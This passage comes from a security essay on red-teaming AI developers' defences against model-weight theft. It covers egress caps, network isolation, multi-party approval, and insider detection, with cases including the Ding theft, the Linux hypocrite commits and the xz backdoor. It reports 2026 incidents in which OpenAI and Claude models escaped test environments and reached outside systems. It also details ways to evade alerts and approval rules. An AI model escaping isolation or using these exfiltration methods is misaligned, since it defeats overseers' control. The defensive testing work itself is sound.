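How long a theft takes depends on the total rate at which data can leave the protected environment, so testing one capped connection is not enough. RAND's SL3 limit applies only to some of the interfaces to the weights. A developer could meet that limit on the research server while a backup system on the same network sends data at full speed, which on an ordinary 10-gigabit link is fast enough to move 200 GB in 160 seconds.

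The testers should list every route out of each environment that holds the weights, along with its cap, its alert threshold and the fastest transfer they achieved. They can start with the developer's network records, but should also look for routes that aren't in them. They should then add up the rates of the routes that a thief could use at the same time.

They also need to know whether a cap applies to each machine or to all machines together, because production servers often hold copies of the same model. If each server may send 100 GB a year, a thief who controls 20 of them can collect 2 TB a year without any server exceeding its cap. At that rate, stealing a 200 GB copy takes about five weeks.

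The other essential number is the slowest transfer rate that raises an alert. Testers can find it by sending harmless data at a very low rate and increasing the rate in steps until somebody reacts. Starting low avoids an early alarm, which would put the defenders on guard for the rest of the test. The testers should repeat the measurement with the data split among several accounts and destinations, and again at night or during a large training run, when normal traffic may hide more.

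Each step of the test has to last longer than the longest period over which the detection system totals traffic. If the system checks monthly totals, a transfer that goes unnoticed for two days has not tested that check. The test yields a transfer rate that triggers no alert, and dividing the size of a useful copy of the weights by that rate gives the time a patient thief would need. At 50 KB a second, for example, 200 GB would take about 46 days.

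The report should include this calculation even when the testers fail to get a complete copy, because many slow thefts would take longer than a 12-week exercise. Under a cap of 100 GB a year, the testers can remove at most 23 GB in 12 weeks, however badly the alarms work. Reporting only that they failed to steal the 200 GB stand-in would credit the developer's defenses for a failure that was inevitable in such a short exercise.

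Testers should also try to break or change the cap. Someone with an administrator's account may be able to raise a limit set in software, exempt a machine from it, or create more accounts, each with its own quota. If the limit is a slow cable, as RAND suggests for SL4, testers can confirm that it is in place and that no faster cable runs beside it.

### Routes that have to be fast

Some legitimate transfers are as large as a theft. A developer that opens a new data center has to send the whole model there. During training, the developer also saves regular snapshots of the model and may copy them to another site. A 100-gigabit-per-second link moves 2 TB in under three minutes. Under a cap of 3 KB a second, the same transfer would take about 20 years, so replication between data centers needs an exception or a separate connection.

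On these routes, the destination of a transfer matters more than its speed. Testers should try to add a new destination, redirect an existing transfer or put the stand-in weights among files that the system already copies every night. Anthropic's list includes a technical block on writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter, which addresses part of this problem. Testers could check such a block by trying to copy the stand-in weights to a storage account they own.

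The testers then have to check the outbound limit at every site that receives a copy of the weights, because the loosest one is the effective limit. If the second data center has a looser cap, a thief can wait for the developer's own replication to carry the weights there and then remove them under that cap.

Volume alerts are also harder to set on a fast route. If a site normally sends 50 TB a day, an extra 200 GB is 0.4 percent of the traffic and may look like ordinary variation. The developer can instead compare each transfer with a list of approved ones and investigate any that doesn't match. Testers can check this by sending an unlisted transfer of ordinary size and measuring how long it takes anyone to ask about it.

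### Checking isolation continuously

In RAND's automated test for SL4, software inside the protected environment keeps trying to contact a machine on the internet. This test shows whether a route out exists, while the measurements above show how much data a route can carry and whether anyone notices.

Running such a test continuously helps because networks change often. An engineer may open a connection for a repair and forget to close it. A yearly exercise would find the opening six months later on average, whereas an hourly attempt would usually find it within the hour. The developer still needs the cap on outbound data, because even an hour can be too long when a 10-gigabit link can carry 4.5 TB in that time.

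A lack of alarms from the software is reassuring only if the software works. It may have crashed, or someone may have blocked the outside machine's address while leaving the rest of the internet reachable. The developer can check by occasionally opening a known route in a test area and confirming that the software's attempt to connect gets through and raises an alarm. The software should also run on every kind of machine that holds the weights and try each type of connection the network offers. It shouldn't carry real weights.

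Two sets of incidents disclosed in 2026 illustrate why isolation needs such checks. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a sealed test environment during an evaluation, and had reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that OpenAI later published an independent review by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

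The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its September 2026 assessment of the findings describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The people running the tests believed the environment was isolated, and Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment built by an outside partner had left the connection open.

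The incidents took a long time to find. In a letter to Anthropic published by his House office, US congressman Greg Casar complained that the earliest case disclosed at that point had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic had meanwhile found a case from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months because the company's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

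These incidents are good evidence that capable organizations can be wrong about whether a system is connected to the internet. They are not evidence that anyone can steal weights from either company, since they happened in test environments and Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the three incidents it reported in July. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defense, the environment's configuration, and now wants the isolation verified before every cybersecurity evaluation.

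RAND's automated attempts would probably have caught the misconfiguration at once, because an ordinary connection to the internet would have succeeded. They might well have missed the flaw in OpenAI's environment, where the normal routes were closed and the models found a new one. To find such openings, Anthropic now asks its partners to have the model look for ways out of the environment before an evaluation, under close human supervision and without internet access.

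### Whether the limits are worth their cost

RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about limiting the output of systems that can access the weights. Some considered these limits incredibly useful and thought they would not significantly restrict legitimate work, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm it.

The case for limits is that they work whether the thief used a stolen password, a bribed engineer or an unknown software flaw, because the weights have to leave through the same narrow connection. A theft that takes months also gives defenders many more chances to notice it, including through mistakes unrelated to bandwidth. Limits are more practical where a model produces only text, because each customer needs very little data.

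The case against outbound limits is that a service with many customers can send out more data each day than a thief would need to take. In the estimates by Brown and colleagues, 100 million people each receive 30 KB of text a day. That totals 3 TB, which is more than the whole 2 TB model, and pictures and video would add far more. A limit on the total that was low enough to stop a theft would also stop the service. The developer would need separate limits on many small groups of machines, and would have to prevent a thief from taking a little from each.

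Outbound data limits conflict more sharply with researchers' work. If someone studies a model's internal workings by recording 16,000 numbers, at two bytes each, for every token that passes through one layer, a monthly quota of 1 GB would let them take out the data for only about 31,000 tokens, or about 23,000 words, much less than a novel. The researcher could instead analyze the numbers inside the protected environment and take out only the conclusions, but then the tools would have to run there, and exploratory work would be slower.

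Total isolation is even more burdensome. In the May 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic said that after initial discussions it was skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. This skepticism is about the strictest option, and the company itself uses bandwidth limits.

Both groups of experts may be right about different environments. A low cap seems well suited to a server that produces only text for a known number of users. It is much harder to justify on a research cluster and impossible to justify on a replication link. An exercise can help settle the matter at a particular developer by measuring how much a cap disrupts legitimate work as well as how much it protects. Before enforcing a cap, the developer can run it for a month in a mode that only records what it would have blocked. The claim that the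 cap does severe harm is weak if it would have interrupted only 3 legitimate jobs out of 10,000. If it would have interrupted 3,000, researchers will soon demand exemptions, and the testers should look for those first.

### Thefts that a cap cannot stop

An employee who carries out a disk doesn't use the network, so only physical security can stop this kind of theft. A 2 TB drive fits in a pocket, and a 200 GB copy of the weights fits on a memory card.

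A cap also doesn't restrain anyone who controls the equipment that enforces it. That may include staff at a cloud provider, whose access was the main concern of *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Testers should test the cap from the provider's side or state that they did not.

Some valuable information is too small for a cap on outbound data to protect. A description of a model's architecture may fit in a few pages. A competitor can also train an imitation on a model's answers without taking the weights. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report treats roughly 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful attack of this kind. At 50 KB each, they would total 500 MB, half of one researcher's monthly quota in RAND's example.

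Finally, a thief may get the developer to copy the weights for them. When someone with the right permissions approves a transfer to a new data center, the weights leave at full speed for a destination on the approved list, and no alarm should go off. If the request was dishonest, only the people who had to approve it could have stopped the theft.

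## Testing multi-party authorization

Multi-party authorization can stop a dishonest request to copy the weights only if the software reliably enforces it and the approvers review the request carefully.

### What the rule covers and how a system enforces it

RAND recommends the tightest access rules for direct access to the weights, code that can access them, and any code or configuration file that affects the system's security. The last category is easy to overlook, but an engineer who can change the program that checks for approvals can bypass the approval requirement.

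At SL3, at least two people must approve each update to sensitive code, and security staff must review any sensitive action before it happens. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each full copy of the weights. The approval covers a fixed number of copies, and the developer monitors and records the copying. SL4 also requires at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the weight interface's code and making it, so that other people can see the change and block it.

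In May 2025, Anthropic described its system for controlling access to model weights. An employee who needs access logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason, and gets authorization from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. For code that protects the weights, the company requires extra reviews of some changes, a cryptographic signature on every change, and a designated team to own each critical part.

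To enforce multi-party authorization, software has to check that the approver is a different person from the requester, is on the list of approvers, and approved exactly this request. It should issue a temporary credential only if all three checks pass. If the requester already holds a credential that works without approval, the rule is only a company policy that they can bypass.

The exercise plan should also define how many people "two-party" authorization requires. In Anthropic's system for access, a dishonest employee needs one colleague's approval. RAND's rule for code, read literally, requires two approvers, so a dishonest author would need approval from two colleagues if the author doesn't count as an approver.

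### Three questions that need different tests

An exercise should test three things, which no single setup can cover: whether someone can get around the rule technically, whether an approver would notice a bad request, and whether anything would stop two people working together or one attacker with two accounts.

| What the testers have | Can they bypass the rule? | Would an approver notice? | Would anything stop two people? |
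|---|---|---|---|
| One employee's account | Tested | Tested only if real approvers receive realistic requests | Not tested |
| Two accounts, one of them an approver's | Tested | Not tested, because the testers approve their own request | Tested |

RAND wants testers to have employee credentials but doesn't ask that they have both a requester's and a matching approver's. A team with one researcher's account could spend 12 weeks attacking the approval software, fail, and report that multi-party authorization held. That result would be good evidence about the software, but it wouldn't show whether an approver simply approves every request.

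Having a member of the control team play the approver doesn't help, because that person knows the request is a test.

### Looking for a way around the rule

RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass the approval rule for security-relevant code. It names three possible routes: a built-in feature such as a "force submit" button, a different access path such as opening the files directly instead of through the usual tools, and an existing software flaw.

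In its May 2025 report, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining work, but did not specify which controls had them. Most large companies probably have some, so testers should ask for a list of known exceptions on the first day, then look for unlisted ones.

Testers with one account can try to:

- approve their own request through a second account, a shared account or an automated job;
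- add themselves or a friend to the list of approvers;
- get a harmless request approved and then change it;
- reuse an old approval, or keep a session open after the permission has expired;
- declare an emergency.

Testers should pay particular attention to requests that are changed after approval. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, including minor updates to changes that people have already approved. This saves engineers time, but someone has to decide which updates are minor, and altering one line can remove a security check. Testers should submit a few alterations like this to approved changes and see which ones are sent back to a person.

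Emergency access is harder to judge because a developer has good reason to want it. If the production service fails at night and the only available engineer can't find an approver, the outage will last longer without an override. The testers should find out who can use the override, whether using it alerts anyone, and how often people used it in the past year. Two uses would be consistent with emergencies, but 200 would mean that the override is the normal way in and that an attacker who uses it will look like everyone else.

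A single working bypass disproves the claim that the multi-party authorization rule can't be bypassed. Failing to find one is less conclusive, but it supports the claim much more strongly if the testers had the approval system's code and design.

### How well approvers notice

There is little public evidence about the people who approve access to model weights. The best-known cases come from banking and open-source software, and they went wrong in different ways.

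In August 2020, Citibank was supposed to send $7.8 million in interest to lenders of its client Revlon, a cosmetics company. It also sent nearly $900 million of its own money, paying off loans that were not due for another three years. According to the trial judge's findings, three people handled the payment: one entered it, another checked it, and a senior manager gave the final approval. To keep the loan principal inside the bank, they had to fill in three fields in the payment software, but all three believed one was enough. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank but did not show how much, and since the interest was supposed to leave, the warning looked normal.

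A court first let some of the lenders keep the money. That ruling would have cost Citibank $500 million, according to Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), but an appeals court reversed it in September 2022.

If each of the three had independently missed one such error in ten, all three would have missed only one in a thousand. But they shared the same wrong idea of how the software worked, so their mistakes weren't independent. A developer therefore can't assume that a third approver makes a rule ten times stronger. The developer may gain more from a screen that shows approvers what the request will do, such as "copies 2 TB to a storage account that nobody has used before".

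Unlike Citibank's staff, the developers who review changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, faced deliberate deception in August 2020. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent them patches, or proposed changes, that contained flaws. Wu and Lu (2020) wrote in *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)* that their goal was to improve the security of the process by which open-source projects accept patches.

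The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board investigated the following spring. Lu (2021) quotes its report in full in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* and confirms the findings with one small addition. The researchers had sent four patches under two false names. Reviewers recognized the three flawed patches as wrong, and the first replies took about four and a half hours, seven hours and six days. Reviewers accepted the fourth patch, which the researchers had also meant to be flawed, but it was correct because they had misunderstood how that part of the kernel worked. The board concluded that the review process had worked as intended.

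Catching all three flawed patches is encouraging, but the sample is very small. Reviewers who catch only 37 percent of flawed patches would still catch three in a row about 5 percent of the time. One of the three also copied a bad patch the developers had seen before.

The board's other finding is more useful for designing a test. It organized a second review of 435 patches connected with the university that Linux had accepted over the years. Of these, 349 were correct, 39 were wrong and still needed fixing, and other developers had already found and fixed another 25, so roughly one accepted patch in seven had been wrong. The university's computer science department said in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (University of Minnesota, 2021) that all its patches from before the study were honest attempts to fix bugs. Linux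 reviewers had therefore accepted about 60 accidental flaws, although they caught the three planted ones. These figures don't give a detection rate, because nobody counted the wrong patches that reviewers rejected, but they suggest that a dishonest engineer would have a better chance of getting a malicious change approved if it looked like an ordinary mistake.

The attacker behind the 2024 xz backdoor first became someone others trusted. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. After about two years of useful work, Jia Tan had permission to publish new releases. Two releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor that could have let its owner run commands on affected servers. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found it because logins on his test machine took about half a second longer than they should.

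The xz project didn't require a second approver. Even a careful reader of the public source code would not have seen the whole attack, because part of the malicious code appeared only in the release package. An AI developer has the same problem if people approve one version of the code and the servers run another. At SL3, RAND recommends keeping a protected reference copy of all software that matters to the weights' security and frequently comparing the running copies against it. Testers can check this by changing a harmless line of code on a running test server and measuring how long the alarm takes.

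Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli write in *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) that only luck and manual review stopped the known attempts to plant backdoors in widely used open-source projects. This supports using human reviewers, but a developer would not want to depend on the same outcome, since it was partly luck.

### Testing approvers without deceiving them unfairly

The Minnesota study involved only four patches but caused disproportionate trouble. After a leading security conference accepted the paper, a group of security professionals and academics objected in a letter to the conference's chairs, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, that the study had experimented on people. The university's ethics board appears to have exempted the work from review only in December 2020, four months after the patches went out. When more poor patches arrived from the university in April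 2021, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, suspected another experiment and asked the community to stop accepting anything from the university. The researchers said they had sent these patches in good faith, but by then few people believed them. The researchers withdrew the paper that month.

The board was especially angry about one case, in which a reviewer took the sender for a beginner and spent time explaining how to do the work properly, but the sender ignored the advice.

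In an open letter quoted in AskWoody's *Linux banned University of Minnesota for sending buggy patches*, the researchers explained that they had not asked for permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout. This is a real problem, because an approver who knows that a test request will arrive on a given day will read everything carefully that day.

A developer can get consent for these tests more easily than outside researchers can, because it can ask employees to agree to the program in advance without telling them when a test will come. It would tell new approvers that some requests over the next year will be planted, that none can do any harm, and that nobody will be punished for approving one. Approvers may be a little more careful as a result. If so, the developer should keep the program going, since it wants them to be careful all year.

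Consent has to cover what the testers do. LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* reported that the board recommended a best-practices document for researchers after the affair. A later study of Linux bugs, *A Context-Sensitive, Outlier-Based Static Analysis to Find Kernel Race Conditions* (2024), relied on the resulting guidelines, under which kernel developers consent to receive contributions made in good faith. Because its researchers sent fixes they believed in and deceived nobody, their university waived the ethics review. This kind of consent would not cover a planted request, which is deliberately bad.

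The requests must be harmless even if everyone approves them. A request for weights should lead to the stand-in, and a malicious-looking code change should go to a copy of the system that can't reach production. The control team needs a way, hidden from the approver, to stop each request after approval. Requests should come from the accounts of real colleagues who have agreed to take part, because an approver may refuse a request only because it comes from a stranger, but approve the same request from a friend.

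The developer should report results by type of request, not by approver. Knowing that approvers missed four of five code changes helps the developer improve the review screen, while naming someone who missed one can lead that person to refuse legitimate requests. The developer should tell approvers about each test soon afterwards, including what they could have noticed. Unlike the EU Code's integrity testing, these tests assume that approvers are honest and check whether honest approvers still approve requests they should reject.

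Some evidence can be gathered without deceiving anyone. The approval system's logs show how long people take to decide. If approvers typically take eight seconds to approve a 300-line change to security code, they aren't reading it. The developer can also copy the Linux board and have a second team review several hundred past approvals. This finds mistakes that approvers made when nobody was testing them, and may turn up a real attack.

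### An example with 20 planted requests

Suppose a developer plants 20 bad requests among about 2,000 genuine ones over three months, sending each bad request to a different approver. The bad requests are of four types, with the following results.

| Planted request | Sent | Refused | Refused and reported to security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights with no clear reason | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| A month's access for a one-hour task | 5 | 5 | 1 |
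| A full copy to an unfamiliar storage account | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| A code change that quietly removes a security check | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 15 | 6 |

The approvers refused 75 percent of the 20 requests. With so few requests, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 91 percent. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of reliability, because approvers who miss 14 percent of bad requests would still refuse all 20 about one time in 20.

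The refusal rates for each type of request are more informative than the overall rate. Approvers refused 14 of the 15 requests for access or copies but only one of the five code changes. If the type made no difference, a gap at least this large in this direction would occur about once in 200 tests. The developer should look first at how people review code. Perhaps the approvers don't know that part of the system, or perhaps the deleted line is hard to spot among 300 others on the screen.

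The last column matters because a thief who is refused can ask another approver. Nine of the 15 approvers who refused told nobody. If each new approver behaves like the average of these 20, a thief who keeps asking has a 5/(5 + 6), or about 45 percent, chance of succeeding before anyone reports him. If every refusal were automatically reported to the security team, which would take almost no effort, he would have only one try and a 25 percent chance.

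The developer should also count how many genuine requests the approvers refused, because a person who refuses everything would score 20 out of 20, and colleagues would soon find a way around him. Before the test, the developer should decide what result would count against its claim. If the claim is that a lone insider would probably fail, approving four out of five code changes would count against it, even if the overall score is high.

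### When two people or two accounts are compromised

Even a careful approver won't stop a theft he is taking part in, a problem nuclear facilities have long had to consider. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines the two-person rule as a procedure in which at least two authorized and knowledgeable people are present to verify that activities are authorized. The knowledge requirement matters because someone who can't tell a correct action from a wrong one can at best witness it, and the same is true of an approver who can't read the code he approves. The requirement to be present is stricter than anything in Anthropic's description, which would allow the second person to approve remotely.

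The IAEA's guide to insider threats (Nuclear Security Series No. 8-G) describes insiders by their access, authority and knowledge, and covers the possibility that they may work with each other or with outsiders. An evaluator using this approach chooses particular insiders, writes out how they might carry out a theft, and checks which measures would detect or delay them in time. If the scenario involves two colluding people who normally watch each other, the evaluator can't count the two-person rule as a defense and has to find another measure that would stop them.

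Multi-party authorization still helps a great deal, because a group is less likely to include two thieves than one. Under Nevo's illustrative figure, the 20 people RAND would let make copies have a 33 percent chance of including at least one thief. The chance of at least two is only about 6 percent, and they would also have to find each other before they could cooperate.

That calculation assumes that people turn dishonest independently, but an outside recruiter may approach several of them. RAND points out that a recruiter needn't reveal who he is or what he wants. He can tell an employee who thinks AI is moving too fast that the plan will slow it down, and ask another for a small favor. The second employee may never know about the theft.

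One attacker may be able to defeat multi-party authorization by controlling both the requester's and the approver's accounts. Anyone who takes over the central login system, as CISA's testers repeatedly did, may be able to reset both people's passwords. Software that manages employees' laptops can be just as dangerous if it controls both of their machines. Physical security keys make this harder, but only if one administrator can't register new keys for both people. The testers should therefore check whether one administrator's account is enough to act as both the requester and the approver, since that would let one person authorize access alone.

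To test collusion directly, the control team gives the testers the accounts and keys of a researcher and of someone who can approve her requests. The two-person rule should let them through, so the exercise tests the remaining controls. A request for a full copy of the weights should still reach an executive, and the testers should find out whether the executive reads it or an assistant approves it for him. For ordinary access, the only remaining controls may be the security review, the interface and the egress limit.

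At SL4, the remaining obstacle to changing the weight interface is the 24-hour delay. RAND designed it to stop an attacker who controls several employees' devices from proposing and approving a malicious change overnight. The delay only helps if a third person looks at the change before it takes effect. Testers can propose a harmless change that appears to weaken the interface, approve it from the second account, and see whether anyone objects. They should do this once on a Tuesday morning and once on a Friday evening, when 24 hours may pass before anybody is back at work. They should also try to shorten the wait by marking the change as urgent, or by replacing its contents in the twenty-third hour to see whether the delay restarts.

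The delay also holds up urgent fixes to the interface. If a developer lets engineers skip the wait for security fixes, a thief can label a malicious change as one. The developer can avoid this by letting anyone on the security team shut the interface down immediately, while the repair still waits. Researchers lose a day's work, but the weights are not exposed in the meantime.

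## Testing whether a malicious employee would be detected

When a dishonest employee has permission to use the weights and a colleague has approved the request, it may pass every software check. The developer then depends on somebody noticing the employee. Human detection is harder to test than a firewall because the tester has to imitate a person as well as an attack. Comparing the test with a well-documented theft at Google helps show what the imitation leaves out.

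### What Linwei Ding took, and what exposed him

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centers where it trains and runs large AI models. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google account between May 21, 2022 and May 2, 2023. The files concerned AI chips, the machines built around them and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. The trade secrets in the case were technical documents, not model weights.

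Ding's job gave him access to this material. He copied it into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Google monitored uploads, but according to the business magazine The Wire China's report from the trial, a member of Google's security team testified that this method removed details the monitoring tool relied on, such as the author's identifier and the original folder.

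The company did catch a much smaller upload. On December 2, 2023, Ding sent more files to a second personal account, including some with information about Google employees. An investigator suspected he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues, and interviewed him by video on December 8. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case. Two weeks before the interview, Ding had pitched his own start-up to investors in Beijing. He took the video call from China while an intern scanned his badge at the California office to make it look as if he was there.

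Google learned of the Beijing pitch from an outside tip in the last days of December. About an hour later, it suspended his access. It searched his activity logs and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was about 19 months old. He had already resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing. He received a prison sentence one day short of a year and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google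 engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in a ruling quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If that is right, Google's monitoring missed a thief who wasn't especially skilled, and a more careful one could probably have gone undetected for longer.

### Would an exercise have found the same weaknesses?

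Suppose Google had started a 12-week exercise on May 21, 2022, with a tester who did exactly what Ding did. By the middle of August, the tester would have removed nearly 600 documents without any reaction from Google. The company would have learned about the gap in its monitoring 16 months before the tip.

A hired tester, who wouldn't know the company, would probably have copied the original documents in bulk instead, with the labels that the monitoring tool looked for still attached. The alarm might then have gone off, and Google would have concluded that its monitoring worked. Ding had been taking notes in the same application since his first day, so his method of theft was close to his ordinary way of working. Testers can find such methods by asking employees how they save things for later, and then trying each one.

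An ordinary exercise would also have missed the failure in December. The alarm worked that time, but the investigator accepted a false explanation. Google's logs already contained records of the earlier uploads, but nobody searched them until the tip arrived. A designer can test for this by having the tester make quiet uploads for two months, then a clumsy one that is meant to be caught, and checking whether the investigators find the quiet ones. The tester needs a believable excuse and has to stick to it in the interview, because admitting that it is a test would end the exercise before it had tested the investigation.

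The indictment describes a Google alarm for the badge trick, in which an employee's badge opens a door in one place while their account logs in from another. The Wire China reports that Google nevertheless failed to flag the mismatch. Two consenting employees, one of them abroad, can test such an alarm in a day by reproducing the trick.

No exercise would have reproduced the tip, because testers don't pitch start-ups to investors. An exercise therefore understates the chance that a real thief is eventually found out. But late detection is of little help to an AI developer, which can't recall stolen weights. By the time the tip reached Google, most of the files had been gone for at least eight months.

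Google's difficulty was partly the number of transfers it had to monitor. The Wire China reports that Google's software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day. Ding uploaded 129 files on the first day, or about one in 46,500 of those events. A rule that wrongly flagged one event in 10,000 would have produced about 600 false alarms a day.

Monitoring the weights is a narrower task. If 100 people can run code on them, the security team only has to understand those people's habits and the uses of a small number of files. An employee also couldn't copy terabytes of weights from a screen into a notes application. The case is therefore weak evidence that a developer would miss an employee copying the weights, but better evidence that it would miss or misread earlier signs that something was wrong with that employee.

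### How a hired tester differs from a real insider

The table compares a hired tester who holds an employee's credentials with a dishonest employee. "Too hard" means the tester is more likely to be caught than a real thief, which makes the defenses look better than they are. "Too easy" means the reverse.

| Difference | The hired tester's situation | Effect on the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the systems | Has to search for the weights and for ways out, and the searching may set off alarms | Too hard, unless the developer provides designs that few employees ever see |
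| Patience | Has weeks, and a client who expects results | Too hard |
| Relationships | Has no friends to ask for favors, but also no colleagues who would notice a change | Too hard for favors, too easy for staying unnoticed |
| A normal work pattern | Has no real job to hide the theft in | Usually too hard |
| Motive | Has no rival employer, grudge or secret company that could come to light | Too easy |
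| Fear of being caught | Has nothing to lose | Too easy to begin, too hard to stay quiet |

The entry on work patterns has an exception for monitoring software that learns what is normal for each account and raises an alarm when behavior changes. A new account has no history, so the software may flag everything the tester does, or it may raise no alarms until it has collected a few weeks of data. The designer should find out which, since the second would make the exercise too easy for the tester.

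Fear is the hardest of the six to judge. A real employee might consider stealing the weights and decide against it, while a tester always goes ahead. A fearful employee who does start is likely to move slowly and stop at the first odd question from a manager, but a tester can try ten things in a week. The designer can recreate a little of this caution by paying the tester a bonus for each month without detection, though losing a bonus is a much weaker deterrent than going to prison.

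These biases affect different kinds of detection, so they don't cancel out. Most of the "too hard" entries make the tester easier to spot on the network, so an exercise tends to overstate how well monitoring software would detect a real insider. An alarm that catches a hired tester in the second week might not catch an engineer who has worked there for five years. The "too easy" entries mostly remove signs that people would notice, so the exercise understates how well managers and colleagues would do. If no colleague reports the tester, that proves little, because nothing in the tester's life would prompt a report. A report on the exercise should give separate results for the two kinds of detection.

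### What is known about warning signs

In *The Resource Exfiltration Project*, a US Defense Department study, Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019) collected public information on 83 people who removed material from the department without permission. All were arrested after November 1985 and were convicted or pleaded guilty by the end of 2017. Two researchers coded each case separately for 392 variables, and a third settled any remaining disagreements.

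In 32 of the 83 cases (39 percent), people had noticed concerning behavior or a change in behavior before the arrest. The study counts anyone who noticed, not only colleagues. Nearly a quarter of the thieves had told somebody who was neither an accomplice nor the person they were working for. Overall, 78 percent showed at least one of ten signs taken from methods for preventing violence, which cover things like worrying remarks, planning and upheavals in a person's life.

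Money was the most common motive, but financial problems were among the least common warning signs, along with drinking and drug use. Jaros and colleagues relied on public sources, which may often leave out an employee's debts, so the signs could be more common than they appear. They also found no demographic profile that fits people who steal, although nearly all were men.

The 39 percent is not a detection rate, because people who noticed something may not have reported it. DCSA (2021), the US agency that oversees security at defense contractors, writes that in most cases co-workers admit they noticed something suspicious but did not report it. The study behind the 39 percent also includes only people whom the authorities caught, and they may have been more conspicuous than those who got away.

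It also has no comparison group of honest employees. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, two of whom are thieves, and 5 percent of the honest employees also behave in ways that worry somebody. About 100 honest people would then attract concern, along with, on average, fewer than one of the two thieves. The 5 percent is invented, but with any realistic figure, honest people would still far outnumber thieves among those who attract concern. Concerning behavior therefore justifies a closer look at somebody's access and logs, but it is a very poor reason to accuse them.

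Exercises can test whether employees report suspicious behavior, even though they can't recreate the behavior of a real thief. An employee who has agreed to play the thief could ask a colleague to scan his badge, ask another for a file he doesn't need, and start working alone at odd hours. The developer then counts how many people object and how many tell the security team, and records what the security team does next. The results may reflect office habits more than vigilance. The intern who scanned Ding's badge testified that employees often did this for each other after Google began requiring them to come to the office. A developer that finds the same habit should stop it, since it lets a thief appear to be in the office when he is elsewhere.

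### When insiders take data, and how

Most of the thefts that Jaros and colleagues studied lasted less than two years, and nearly all ended within ten years. A 12-week exercise covers about an eighth of a 22-month theft. This difference in length matters much more if the thief starts with small transfers and gradually increases them than if the thief behaves the same way every week, because software that compares each week with the previous few may classify the larger transfers as normal.

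Stealing weights could be much quicker, because a thief can take the single file in one night if nothing limits the transfer. But if a strict egress limit made it take two years to remove a useful copy, the thief would have to keep going for longer than most of the people in the study did.

Extra monitoring after a resignation is inexpensive, but in Ding's case it would have begun almost eight months after the main series of uploads ended, since he resigned on December 26, 2023. It might still have caught his attempt, two days after resigning, to open a large number of internal documents, including some he had no permission to view. He had also copied the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Testers can check both periods by having the employee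 who plays the thief take some material months before a pretend resignation and some just after it.

The thieves in the defense study most often carried material out the door, usually in an everyday object such as a bag. One took out more than 20,000 pages in his gym bag. A contractor arrested in 2016 allegedly took 50 terabytes, 25 times the size of a two-terabyte model. He allegedly took it over two decades, partly on paper, and kept it in his home, car and shed.

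Jaros and colleagues recommended random physical inspections and fewer places where staff can print or copy critical material. Random inspections offer limited protection for weights because a thief may need only one trip with a memory card. If guards search one person in 20, that thief has a 5 percent chance of being searched, compared with 40 percent for someone who makes ten trips, and the guard still has to find the card. An insider exercise should have the tester put the stand-in weights on a small drive, if the machines allow it, and try to walk out with it on several days and through several exits.

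### Who should play the thief, and for how long

Having a real employee play the malicious insider solves several of the problems in the table. She knows the systems, has friends to ask for favors and has years of normal activity to hide in. She also has real permissions, including any she should have lost when she changed teams. Anthropic's 2025 standard did not cover employees who work with the weights, but if the claim being tested does, she should come from that group.

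Having an employee play the malicious insider also creates new problems. She may hold back to avoid embarrassing friends on the security team, and she probably knows less about attacking computers than a professional. The developer would also be giving one of its staff several months of practice at stealing weights. Pairing her with a hired tester helps with most of these problems. She provides the account, the habits and the advice, while the tester suggests techniques and records everything she does.

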